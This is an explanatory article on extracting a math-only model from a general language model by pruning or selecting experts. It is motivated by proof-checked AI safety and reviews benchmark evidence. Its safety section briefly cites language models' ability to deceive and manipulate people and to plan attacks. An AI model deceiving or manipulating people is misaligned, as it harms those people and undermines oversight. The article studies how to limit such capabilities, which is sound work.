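# Extracting a standalone math-only model from a general language model

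## What a math-only model is for and what extraction must achieve

A math-only model is a neural network that runs by itself, reasons well in mathematics and is weak at everything else. The strongest mathematical systems today are general models, meaning large language models that developers train on broad text and code. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models at mathematics also contain a great deal of knowledge about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnostics. Extraction means taking the mathematical ability out of a general model so that it works without the rest of the model.

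The main reason to want a math-only model is AI safety, because a reader can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a formal language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude, Anthropic's general model, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that a day later independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof checkers. Nobody had to read those lines or judge Claude's honesty to accept them. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes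 that experts must still make sure the theorem in the Lean file is the intended one.

A family of safety proposals called "guaranteed safe AI" builds on the same property. These proposals combine a world model (a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the idea to software. AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove that it meets a specification that humans control, and secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. Finding a proof is hard, but checking it takes little computation, and its validity does not depend on the aims of the system that found it. The prover must therefore be very capable, but in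 principle it need not be trustworthy.

The checker inspects only the proof, but at present a model strong enough to write such proofs can also do much more. Tegmark and Omohundro note that language models in 2023 could already write code, reverse-engineer software, design molecules, plan attacks, and deceive and manipulate people. Checking proofs in Lean doesn't protect against a user who asks the model for something other than a proof, a thief who copies its weights, or what the model does with any tools or network access it has while it works. If the model could do little besides mathematics, losing control of it would do much less harm. Michaud and colleagues argue similarly that narrow models may have fewer dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological and nuclear weapons, may be easier to understand and verify, and lack the breadth of skill needed to act autonomously in the world.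 These arguments rest on what a narrow model would lack, so they are only as strong as the evidence that those capabilities are really missing.

Training a model on mathematics alone may not work. Michaud and colleagues built a toy task that shows how such narrow training can fail. The network receives 64 random bits and four switches. Each switch stands for a small problem, namely whether the number of ones at four particular positions is odd or even. With all four switches on, the network must answer the same question for all sixteen positions together. The researchers trained 40 networks on the sixteen-position problem only, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four small problems, 27 of 40 learned the large one, most of them within 200 million examples. A plausible explanation is that the network first solves the small problems and then combines their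 answers, which it rarely learns to do from the large problem alone. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that narrow training works perfectly well in many domains. Whether advanced mathematics is one of them is an open question. If it isn't, the model has to be trained broadly first and narrowed afterwards.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two components. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write the output of an MLP as a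 sum over its neurons:

y = Σᵢ Hᵢ Vᵢ, where Hᵢ = σ(x · Kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming vector and Kᵢ is the pattern neuron i responds to. Roughly, the more closely x matches Kᵢ, the larger the neuron's activation Hᵢ, which is the output of the nonlinear function σ. The neuron then adds its own vector Vᵢ, scaled by Hᵢ, to the result. The model's weights are the numbers in K and V and their counterparts in the attention heads, and a modest-sized model has billions of them. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

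Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a model does. They set the part's output to zero or to its average and see what changes. Pruning makes the removal permanent. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads, layers or experts instead of scattered single weights. The working network that remains is called a subnetwork. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that is sufficient for one specific behaviour. Distillation copies a model's behaviour without removing any of its parts. It trains a second model, the student, until its output probabilities are close to those of the first model, the teacher.

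### Deleting mathematics and keeping only mathematics

Extracting a math-only model means keeping a general model's mathematical ability while removing everything else. It is easy to confuse this with removing mathematics while keeping everything else, and much of the optimism about math-only models comes from treating the two tasks as mirror images.

Suppose M is the set of parts that mathematics uses and O the set that all other abilities use. Deleting mathematics only requires removing enough of the part of M outside O to break the skill. Extracting mathematics requires keeping all of M, including whatever it shares with O, so the extracted model also keeps any other ability that the shared parts can support. Deletion can therefore succeed even when M and O overlap almost entirely, as long as mathematics depends on some parts outside O. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues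 (2024) destroyed the mathematical ability of a small Llama model by zeroing less than 2 percent of its weights, which damaged other abilities about as much as random pruning does. The model needed those weights to do mathematics, but they are not enough to do it on their own. When the researchers removed all the weights that mattered most to mathematics, including shared ones, the other abilities collapsed too.

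*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) defines a circuit as necessary if performance drops when only that circuit is ablated, and sufficient if performance holds when everything else is ablated. Extraction needs a sufficient set of parts, whereas a necessary set is enough for deletion. Naganna and colleagues ran both tests on simple arithmetic in three Llama models, a "knockout" of the arithmetic neurons and a "keep-only" run, and found the neurons necessary and sufficient. But in the keep-only run they replaced the other MLP neurons with their averages only from layer 16 upwards, leaving every attention head and all the earlier layers intact. Their claim is explicitly about the late MLPs and is fine within that scope. A standalone model would also have to include those heads and early layers, along with whatever else they can do.

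The evidence on how much mathematics overlaps with the rest of a model is mixed. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) traced circuits for ten small tasks in five models. Their main analysis kept the 2.5 percent of connections with the highest scores. Sums in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and the same sums in words gave similar circuits. Circuits for sums were of little use for grammar, such as choosing "is" or "are", and vice versa. This is the most encouraging result for extraction, but it is narrow. The main tests looked only at the first token of each answer. Grade-school word problems, the one task that resembled mathematical reasoning, fell between calculating and rewriting an expression, and no model solved more than 37 percent of them. Kisako and colleagues also warn that circuits with little overlap need not be independent,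 because the few connections they share may be responsible for much of what they do.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, looked for neurons specific to a school subject and found none. They measured how each neuron's activity divides among quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A neuron with no preference would have 25 percent of its activity in each. Of 939,008 neurons in three models, none had more than 60 percent in a single subject, and 99 percent had less than 39 percent. The same method found that about one in a hundred neurons was specific to English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code. However, switching off the 2 percent of neurons most specific to code also hurt mathematics. It cut accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than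 switching off random neurons did, in models that started at only 31 to 41 percent. The exact sizes are uncertain (in one model, switching off random neurons *raised* accuracy by five points), but the drop appears in all three models. Keeping what mathematics needs may therefore preserve much of what programming needs, and programming is one of the abilities a harmless prover should not have. A model that writes Lean proofs could hardly lose all programming ability anyway, because Lean is itself a programming language.

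I think these results are less contradictory than they look, because "mathematics" means different things in them.

Kisako and colleagues studied sums, while Armstrong and colleagues measured the effect on problems that take several steps of reasoning. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) applied the weight-deletion method of Christ and colleagues in English, German, French and Hindi, and also tried strengthening the math-specific weights slightly. When strengthening them corrected a wrong answer, it mostly fixed arithmetic errors and left the logic of the solution largely unchanged. So the part of mathematics that separates easily may be mostly calculation, which a calculator can already do, and the reasoning that a prover needs may sit in the parts of the model that math shares with other tasks.

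Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's competence comes from a large collection of separate, task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm. If it comes from separate circuits, it should be possible to transfer the mathematical ones into a smaller model. If it comes from a single algorithm, an equally strong narrow model may be very hard to make, since it would presumably need that algorithm too.

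### Removing almost everything

Most research on removing abilities has a much narrower goal. Machine unlearning typically tries to remove one hazardous skill from a general model and leave the rest intact. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives help with explosives, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks as examples. It adds that the removal should ideally hold up in unfamiliar situations, such as a foreign language, and under small amounts of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), but that the methods often fail at this. In one experiment in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), researchers removed hazardous biology from a model and then fine-tuned it on 100 biology examples. Within 100 training steps, a model treated with a baseline method was back at 64.5 percent on a biology test, and one treated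 with the researchers' more robust method reached 58.4 percent.

Extracting a math-only model starts from a list of what to keep and removes everything else, whereas unlearning removes only what is on a list. Dangerous abilities can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge, so deleting dangerous items one by one does not reliably remove those abilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) regards this difficulty as inherent to unlearning. Extraction helps because it also removes most of the harmless knowledge that could be combined. However, the result is harder to test, because a team that keeps only mathematics has to show that nearly everything else is absent, while a team that removes biology knows which questions to ask afterwards.

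### Three questions for every route

The fair way to measure how much mathematical ability survives extraction is to compare the extracted model with the original general model on problems hard enough to matter for the intended use. A good score on grade-school word problems is weak evidence that a model can write proofs.

Residual capability is the non-mathematical ability that the extracted model shows without further training. The target need not be zero. A model that reads problems in English has to keep some English, though one that reads and writes only Lean might need far less. Researchers often don't test for residual capability. For example, Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their pruned and distilled models outside the narrow domain.

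Some non-mathematical ability may not show in the extracted model but return after a little further training. This recoverable capability matters as soon as anyone else gets the weights. A pruned model that produces gibberish about chemistry has no residual capability in chemistry but may still have a great deal that is recoverable. Almost any network can learn some chemistry with enough training, so the test needs a standard of comparison. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) proposes that an ability was latent, not removed, if harmless fine-tuning brings it back but does not produce it in a reference model retrained without the data in question. For a math-only model, the equivalent reference is a model trained on data filtered to exclude the unwanted material. A relearning test measures how fast each model learns the skill.

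Five methods could produce a math-only model. Pruning scores the parts of a dense model (one without experts) on mathematical examples and removes those that matter least. Expert selection does the same with the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, keeping those that mathematics uses. Circuit extraction traces the connections behind a mathematical behaviour and tries to run them without the rest of the model. Distillation trains a small student model on the teacher's mathematical output, so the student need not reuse any of the teacher's parts. Retraining with detachable modules uses gradient routing while the general model is being trained. The label on each batch of data determines which parameters that batch may update, so that a skill is learned in a known part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), each layer has a large core for general knowledge and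 small auxiliary modules for particular capabilities. This design makes modules easy to remove, but a math-only model would have to keep its mathematics module and work without most of the core.

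## Pruning a dense model down to its mathematical parts

Pruning is the most direct of the five methods because it cuts down a finished general model. Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who wanted to make a model cheaper to run rather than harmless, and few of them looked closely at which abilities remained besides the target skill.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a calibration set, a sample of text that exercises the skill worth keeping. Many researchers use only 128 passages.
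2. Run the model on the calibration set and score every part for how much it matters there.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring parts until the model reaches the chosen sparsity, which is the fraction of parts removed.
4. Train the remaining network further, usually on examples of the skill, to win back lost performance. This is recovery training, and many researchers skip it because of its cost.

Setting scattered weights to zero leaves every matrix the same shape, and later training can make those weights nonzero again unless the trainer holds them at zero. Structured pruning removes whole rows and columns from the matrices, so later training cannot bring those weights back.

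### Scoring the parts

The simplest rule is to delete the smallest weights. It works badly in large language models, because a small weight still matters if it multiplies a large number. The Wanda score (short for "weights and activations") takes both into account. As Christ and colleagues write it, the score of the weight that connects input j to neuron i is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the calibration set. At each token the weight adds Wᵢⱼ · Xⱼ to the neuron's total, so setting the weight to zero removes that amount. Over the whole calibration set, the size of the change is |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂. The score is therefore exact when only one weight is removed. When half the weights are removed at once, their errors can add up or cancel, and Wanda's score doesn't account for this.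 SparseGPT, a slower method, searches for the sparse matrix whose outputs stay closest to those of the original layer.

Wanda needs no gradients, but it only measures the change inside one layer. An important change there may make no difference to the model's answer. Michaud and colleagues score a part by its effect on the final loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. They call the true effect the ablation score: the absolute change in average loss when the part g is gone. Measuring it takes a separate run for every part, which is too slow for a language model with many thousands of neurons, so they estimate it with an attribution score:

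ŝ_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ) |, summed over the weights θᵢ in part g

The gradient ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the loss L changes with the weight θᵢ. Removing the weight sets it to zero, a change of −θᵢ, so multiplying the gradient by −θᵢ estimates the effect on the loss. One gradient calculation provides these estimates for every part of the model. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the weight goes to zero, which is often false. In Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to), so the estimates for those dimensions were nearly useless.

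### A worked example

Take a neuron with four incoming weights, and suppose that two of them have to go.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Activation norm on math | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Wanda score on math** | **2.0** | **3.0** | **1.5** | **0.5** |
| Activation norm on other text | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Wanda score on other text** | **0.5** | **4.0** | **0.3** | **3.0** |

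The top two weights for math are 1 and 2. Choosing by size alone would have kept weights 2 and 4, although math hardly uses weight 4. The top two weights for other text are also 2 and 4, so only weight 1 is math-specific.

Deleting weight 1 hurts performance on math and barely affects performance on other text. But keeping only weight 1 removes weight 2, the most important weight for math. Both weights have to be kept for the neuron to still do math, and weight 2 is also the most important weight for other text.

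MathNeuro, a deletion method by Christ and colleagues, applies this subtraction to whole models. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, they computed Wanda scores on 500 math problems and on 500 samples of reading comprehension or general knowledge. In each layer, they listed the top-scoring weights for each kind of text, trying cut-offs from 0.01 to 15 percent, and selected the weights that appeared only on the math list. Zeroing these weights eliminated performance on GSM8K and on three other math tests not used in the selection, so the weights evidently matter for more than one dataset.

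In the small Llama model, the math list held the top 15 percent of weights, but the math-specific ones made up less than 2 percent of the model, so more than four-fifths of the math list was also on the list for other text. Two random samples of 100 or more problems picked out about 95 percent of the same math-specific weights, so this result isn't sampling noise. The math-specific weights were also spread roughly evenly over the layers, so there was no mathematical block to cut out.

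MathNeuro removes math ability from a model but does not extract it into a separate one. Christ and colleagues never ran the math-specific weights without the rest, and a math-only model would need all the weights important for math, including those also important for other tasks.

### How much mathematics survives

*Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning* (Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real extraction. The researchers used Wanda to remove half the weights of four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, calibrating on mathematics, code, translation or commonsense reasoning, and did no recovery training. In every model, calibrating on mathematics gave the highest mathematical accuracy after pruning. GSM8K accuracy still fell from 46.4 to 36.2 percent in Gemma-7B and from 32.9 to 27.8 percent in Mistral-7B. Across the four models,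 these pruned versions kept 62 to 85 percent of the original accuracy.

The choice of calibration set changed which weights survived. Two versions of Gemma pruned for mathematics had more weights in common than a version pruned for mathematics and one pruned for translation. However, commonsense accuracy stayed about the same whichever set the researchers used, and models pruned for mathematics kept much of their coding ability. Puccioni and colleagues suggest that a model needs common knowledge to understand any request, so every calibration set protects it. For someone who wants a math-only model, the drawback is that pruning can remove half the weights without removing much general ability.

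Removing whole neurons reduces mathematical ability more. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the target model by its language, domain and task. Its method, Cus-Prun, runs documents of each type through the model and measures how much a layer's output changes when one neuron is removed. It deletes only neurons that have little influence on the output for every type of document. For mathematics in German, Chinese and Thai, the documents were Wikipedia articles in the target language and GSM8K problems in English. Removing 25 percent of the model, without further training, lowered accuracy on translated grade-school math problems from 41.2 to 30.1 percent in Llama3-8B and from 69.5 to 43.1 percent in Llama3-70B.

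General knowledge survived pruning better than mathematics did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from law to medicine, the average over several pruned versions fell from 63.1 to 54.7 percent for the smaller model and from 78.8 to 66.6 percent for the larger one. After subtracting the 25 percent that guessing would score, the pruned models kept about 77 percent of their MMLU score, compared with 73 percent (smaller model) and 62 percent (larger model) of their mathematics score. Cus-Prun was designed to keep general ability, so it keeps any neuron needed for German Wikipedia text, whether or not mathematics uses it. A team that wanted only mathematics could leave out the Wikipedia text, although Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

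ShortGPT, a rival method in the same comparison, deletes entire layers that seem redundant and gives a more extreme result. It cut Llama3-70B's accuracy from 82.7 to 5.6 percent on GSM8K, but only from 78.8 to 75.5 percent on MMLU. A plausible reason is that a GSM8K word problem requires a long series of correct steps, while an MMLU multiple-choice question requires only one correct letter. Crude pruning can therefore destroy mathematical ability first and leave knowledge mostly intact, which is the opposite of what extraction needs.

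*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of how mathematical ability declines as more neurons are removed. The researchers pruned two Qwen models that were already specialised in mathematics. They scored each neuron by taking its average activation on GSM8K problems, subtracting its average activation on general questions and everyday conversation, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation. They removed the lowest-scoring neurons from the MLPs, left the attention heads alone, and then gave each pruned model a short round of recovery training on GSM8K's training problems. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

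| MLP neurons removed | 7B model, pruned | 7B model, after recovery | 1.5B model, pruned | 1.5B model, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | – | 84.0 | – |
| 10% | 92.2 | 92.6 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 88.3 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| 30% | 68.7 | 80.6 | 47.4 | 63.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 73.8 | 22.4 | 51.3 |

Accuracy falls slowly until 15 or 20 percent of the neurons are removed, then much faster. When Siam and colleagues instead removed the most math-specific neurons first, the models collapsed after losing about 10 percent, so the scores do identify neurons that matter. But a model that has lost 35 percent of its MLP neurons still has the rest and every attention head, which leaves much room for other abilities.

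The effect on those abilities is less clear. In conversation and on general questions, the pruned models' answers differed more from the original models' answers than those of randomly pruned models did. Similarity to the original answer is a weak measure of ability, though, because a differently worded answer can be just as good. The researchers also left code out of the text that counted against keeping a neuron, because they thought code and mathematics probably share structure, so their method did not target programming ability.

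### What the calibration set changes

The best results for harder mathematics come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, noticed that a standard calibration set poorly represents what such a model processes in use, because it contains only other people's text and most of the tokens the model processes are its own. They had the unpruned model solve the calibration problems and scored the weights on its reasoning as well as on the problems.

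Researchers removed half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, using different calibration texts to choose which weights to remove. The original model scored 93.6 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. After pruning, it scored 74.4 percent with calibration on ordinary web text, 81.2 percent with the problem statements alone, and 90.0 percent with the problem statements and the model's own reasoning. None of the pruned versions had any recovery training. Even with the best calibration, a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy, falling from 83.2 to 66.4 percent.

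In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the same 7-billion-parameter model, again removing half the weights. They also tested it outside mathematics, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Calibrating on textbook-style solutions to math problems left the model scoring 7 to 8 percentage points higher on hard mathematics than calibrating on web text did. The science score was about 24 percent, roughly what guessing would give on four-option questions. Taken by itself, this looks like a first step toward a math-only model.

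When Xiang and colleagues calibrated on the model's own reasoning about the same math problems, most math scores improved further and the science score rose to 35.1 percent. Harder math problems worked better for calibration than easy ones, and they also preserved 8.6 points more of the science score. Nothing in the calibration set was about biology or chemistry. The most likely explanation is that the low-scoring model still had the science knowledge but had lost the ability to reason its way to an answer. If so, its near-chance score was a poor measure of the knowledge left in its weights. This also suggests that better calibration will not resolve the conflict between keeping math and removing science, because the reasoning that hard math needs is also useful for chemistry.

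At mild sparsity, the choice of calibration set may hardly matter. *EfficientXpert* (Zhao, Pitts and Qin, 2025) removed 30 percent of the weights of a small Qwen model trained for health tasks. Calibrating on medical text and on general web text gave overlapping results across 30 random seeds. The paper did not test mathematics, but a plausible explanation is that when most weights stay, almost any sample of text will protect the important ones.

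### Group lasso and entangled skills

All these methods take the network as training left it. An alternative is to reorganise it first, so that the wanted skill occupies fewer parts. Group-lasso regularisation does this by continuing to train the model on the wanted task with an extra penalty:

total loss = L + λR, where R = Σ_g √(Σ θᵢ²)

The inner sum runs over the weights of one group, such as all the weights into and out of a neuron, and the outer sum runs over groups. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to R. The more familiar penalty, the sum of squared weights, pushes less as weights shrink, so few of them reach zero. The group-lasso penalty pulls each group toward zero with the same strength λ, however small the group has become. Neurons that help with the task withstand this pull, while the rest shrink to almost nothing and can be removed.

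Michaud and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of their toy parity (odd-or-even) task. Each network learned two unrelated families of problems, each with three small problems and one large problem that combined them. They tried to keep one family's large problem and remove the other family's. They scored the neurons by ablation on the problem they wanted to keep, removed the lowest scorers, and trained the network on that problem for 1,000 more steps. That is too few steps to learn it from scratch, so any recovery meant that some of the original mechanism had survived.

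They pruned each network as much as they could while still being able to recover 98 percent accuracy on the wanted problem. In many networks, a little training could then also recover part of the unwanted skill. In others, that skill was permanently lost. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, even with the same task and method. Some neurons had high scores on problems from both families, even though the families were unrelated. Apparently nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to keep unrelated skills separate.

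The result changed when the researchers trained the network on the wanted problem for 10,000 steps with a group lasso penalty. They could then prune further, and they could not restore the network's ability to solve the unwanted problem at any level of sparsity. This is the best evidence that pruning can remove a skill rather than just hide it. However, it comes from tiny networks and two skills designed to share nothing, while mathematics overlaps with the other skills of a language model.

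### Comparing pruning with distillation and with chance

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with distillation on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The general network recognised all ten digits, and the narrow task was to recognise the even ones with at least 97 percent accuracy. Both pruning methods (group lasso, and attribution scores followed by recovery training) produced smaller networks from less data than distillation or training from scratch. Only aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97 percent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. It often worked best to prune the network quickly to its final size, despite the loss of accuracy, and then retrain it.

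They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, with Python code as the narrow task. Pruning alone raised the loss quickly, but a modest amount of training on Python lowered it again. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models predicted Python better than small models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison doesn't count Llama's earlier training, which the pruned models benefit from. They also inherit whatever else Llama learned. A distilled model that starts from random weights inherits nothing directly, which is one reason to consider distillation even if it is less efficient.

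Group lasso also made Llama easier to prune, though it slightly increased the model's loss. But pruning without it and then retraining seemed more efficient, so the researchers used that approach for their main comparison. That comparison therefore left out the one method that had reliably removed the unwanted skill from the parity networks. Nobody knows whether group lasso would have removed unwanted skills from Llama too, because the researchers did not test any of the Llama or MNIST networks outside the target task.

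Their last finding is a problem for the whole approach, because removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts with the lowest attribution scores. Pruning by score was better at first, but recovery training closed the gap. In one comparison, both versions had lost half their neurons and a fifth of the residual stream. When the version pruned by score got back to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned version was at 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model has no clear division into Python neurons and non-Python neurons, or at least none that can be found with attribution scores. There may still be a division that the scores don't capture, given how poor they were for the residual stream.

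Siam and colleagues found that selective pruning beat random pruning in every model and at every level, which seems to contradict this. But they compared the two before recovery training, when Michaud and colleagues also saw an advantage for scoring. The results are consistent if scoring affects how damaged the model is at first and recovery training determines its final performance. In that case, choosing the right parts saves training time but does little to separate one skill from another. If recovery training can restore a model's Python skills from a random half of the model, it can probably restore much besides mathematics from a half chosen for mathematics.

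### Signs that pruning has gone too far

Over-pruned models often become slower. When Lucas and colleagues removed half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model using web text for calibration, the time it needed for the MATH-500 test rose from 23 to 135 minutes. The pruned model wrote much longer chains of thought that led to worse answers. When the calibration set included the model's own reasoning, the test took 35 minutes.

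Siam and colleagues also counted outputs in which the model got stuck repeating symbols or phrases, or never produced the token that ends an answer. This happened in less than 1 percent of outputs from the original 7-billion-parameter math model, in 28 percent after 20 percent of the MLP neurons were removed, and in nearly all after 30 percent were removed. The model with 30 percent removed still answered 69 percent of the problems correctly, because it usually finished the solution and then failed to stop. A rule that cuts off the output would fix this. Loops that start in the middle of the reasoning are more serious because they leave no answer, and they became more common as more neurons were removed.

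Easy tests can understate the damage. In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, the model calibrated on web text lost only 3.3 points on GSM8K, scoring 89.4 percent, but it lost more than 10 points on every harder test.

None of these signs is evidence of safety, because the stopping rule or the small amount of training that makes a damaged model useful for mathematics may also restore other abilities.

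### What recovery training brings back

Recovery training can repair a lot of the damage from pruning. After Siam and colleagues removed 35 percent of the MLP neurons from a 7-billion-parameter model, recovery training raised its accuracy from 58 to 74 percent and cut stuck outputs from nearly 100 to 18 percent. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. But the training and test problems both came from GSM8K, so the result is little evidence of how well this works for harder mathematics.

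Training before or during pruning may work better than training afterwards. Zhao, Pitts and Qin removed half the weights of a Llama model in three ways and tested the results on a legal task. Accuracy dropped by 62 percent when they pruned first and trained afterwards, by 37 percent when they trained first, and by 10 percent when they alternated the two. On a medical task the differences were small. If mathematics behaves like the legal task, a team that chooses which weights to keep before any training removes some that the trained model would have used.

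Recovery training improves whatever skills are needed to predict its data, which is a risk for a math-only model. General web text would rebuild general language ability along with the mathematics. A purely mathematical set is safer, but it can still strengthen parts of the model that mathematics shares with other skills, and the usual sources of mathematical text also contain physics, programming and finance. In the parity networks where the two skills were entangled, a short round of training revived some of the skill that pruning had supposedly removed. No one has yet run the equivalent test on a language model pruned for mathematics, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

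The usual advice for restoring a pruned model's performance makes this problem worse. Siam and colleagues suspect that their model's recovery was incomplete because the training data was too uniform, and they recommend more diverse data. That makes sense if accuracy is the only goal, but each added topic could also restore an ability that pruning was meant to remove. Lean proofs would be about the narrowest recovery data available for a prover, but none of these groups tried them.

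## Keeping only the mathematical experts of a mixture-of-experts model

Researchers who prune a dense model have to work out which parts of it serve which skill, whereas a mixture-of-experts model is already divided into thousands of experts. Its routers only partly separate mathematics from other work, so deleting experts does not isolate it cleanly, but the results are better than for dense models. With half its experts, one very large model solves competition problems as well as it does with all of them, while several other skills get clearly worse.

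### How routing works

The main test case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. As Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain, a router is just a matrix P with one row per expert. Multiplying P by the token's current vector h gives every expert a score. The router selects the highest scorers and turns their scores into gate values gᵢ, which usually add up to 1. The layer then computes

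output = Σᵢ gᵢ · Eᵢ(h), summed over the selected experts

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and the model adds the result to h.

Deleting an expert makes the router use the next-highest-scoring expert in its place and rescale the gate values. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) calculate in *REAP the Experts* that most of the error comes from this substitution. At any token, the substitution error is at most the deleted expert's gate value times the sum of the lengths of the two experts' output vectors. An expert whose gate values are always small is therefore fairly safe to delete.

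### The EASY-EP method

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, wanted DeepSeek-R1 to fit on one eight-GPU machine instead of two. Their method, EASY-EP, has four steps:

1. Take 25 problems from the 2023 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and have the full model solve them.
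2. Run the problems and the model's solutions through the model once, recording which experts each token uses.
3. Score every expert in every layer.
4. Keep the 128 or 64 experts with the highest scores in each layer and delete the rest, with no further training.

The score of expert i adds up three factors over all tokens t:

scoreᵢ = Σₜ gᵢₜ · ‖eᵢₜ‖ · (1 − cos(hₜ, h̃ₜ))

The gate value gᵢₜ is the weight the router gave the expert, and ‖eᵢₜ‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. An expert with a high gate value can still matter little if its output is short. The last factor compares the token's vector before the experts run (hₜ) with the vector afterwards (h̃ₜ). If the experts barely change the vector's direction, the cosine is close to 1 and the token contributes little.

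Suppose a token gives expert A a gate value of 0.5 and expert B 0.1, but A's output has length 2 and B's has length 20. Multiplying gate value by length gives 1 for A and 2 for B, so B matters more. If the cosine is 0.99, the token adds 0.01 to A's score and 0.02 to B's. If the cosine is 0.6, the token adds 0.4 to A's score and 0.8 to B's.

The scoring method greatly affects accuracy. With 64 experts per layer, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 72.81 percent with the full score, 70.00 percent without the output length, 65.33 percent without the change in direction, and 2.67 percent with gate values alone.

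### How much mathematics survives

The table shows DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in percent on three contests, none of which supplied calibration problems. HMMT is a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Experts kept per layer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.08 | 66.67 | 44.38 |
| 128, chosen by EASY-EP | 79.17 | 68.33 | 45.31 |
| 64, chosen by EASY-EP | 72.81 | 55.10 | 38.02 |
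| 128, chosen at random | 8.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 64, chosen at random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the two-point gain with 128 experts amounts to less than one problem. The safer conclusion is that deleting half the experts caused no measurable loss. Keeping only a quarter of the experts does lower scores, especially on the two 2025 contests.

The choice of experts clearly matters here. In the dense model that Michaud and colleagues pruned, random pruning did about as well as targeted pruning after recovery training. Dong and colleagues did no recovery training, so the two results don't conflict. It is unknown whether such training would also restore performance when a random half of DeepSeek-R1's experts is kept. All three contests ask for a final answer, not a proof, so the scores are only indirect evidence about a model meant to write Lean.

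### What else the math version can do

Dong and colleagues also tested the 128-expert math version outside mathematics. The table also shows the share of the full model's score that this version kept. The last column corrects this share for guessing, assuming four options per question.

| Test | Full model | Math version | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.08 | 79.17 | 103% | – |
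| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.32 | 46.11 | 73% | – |
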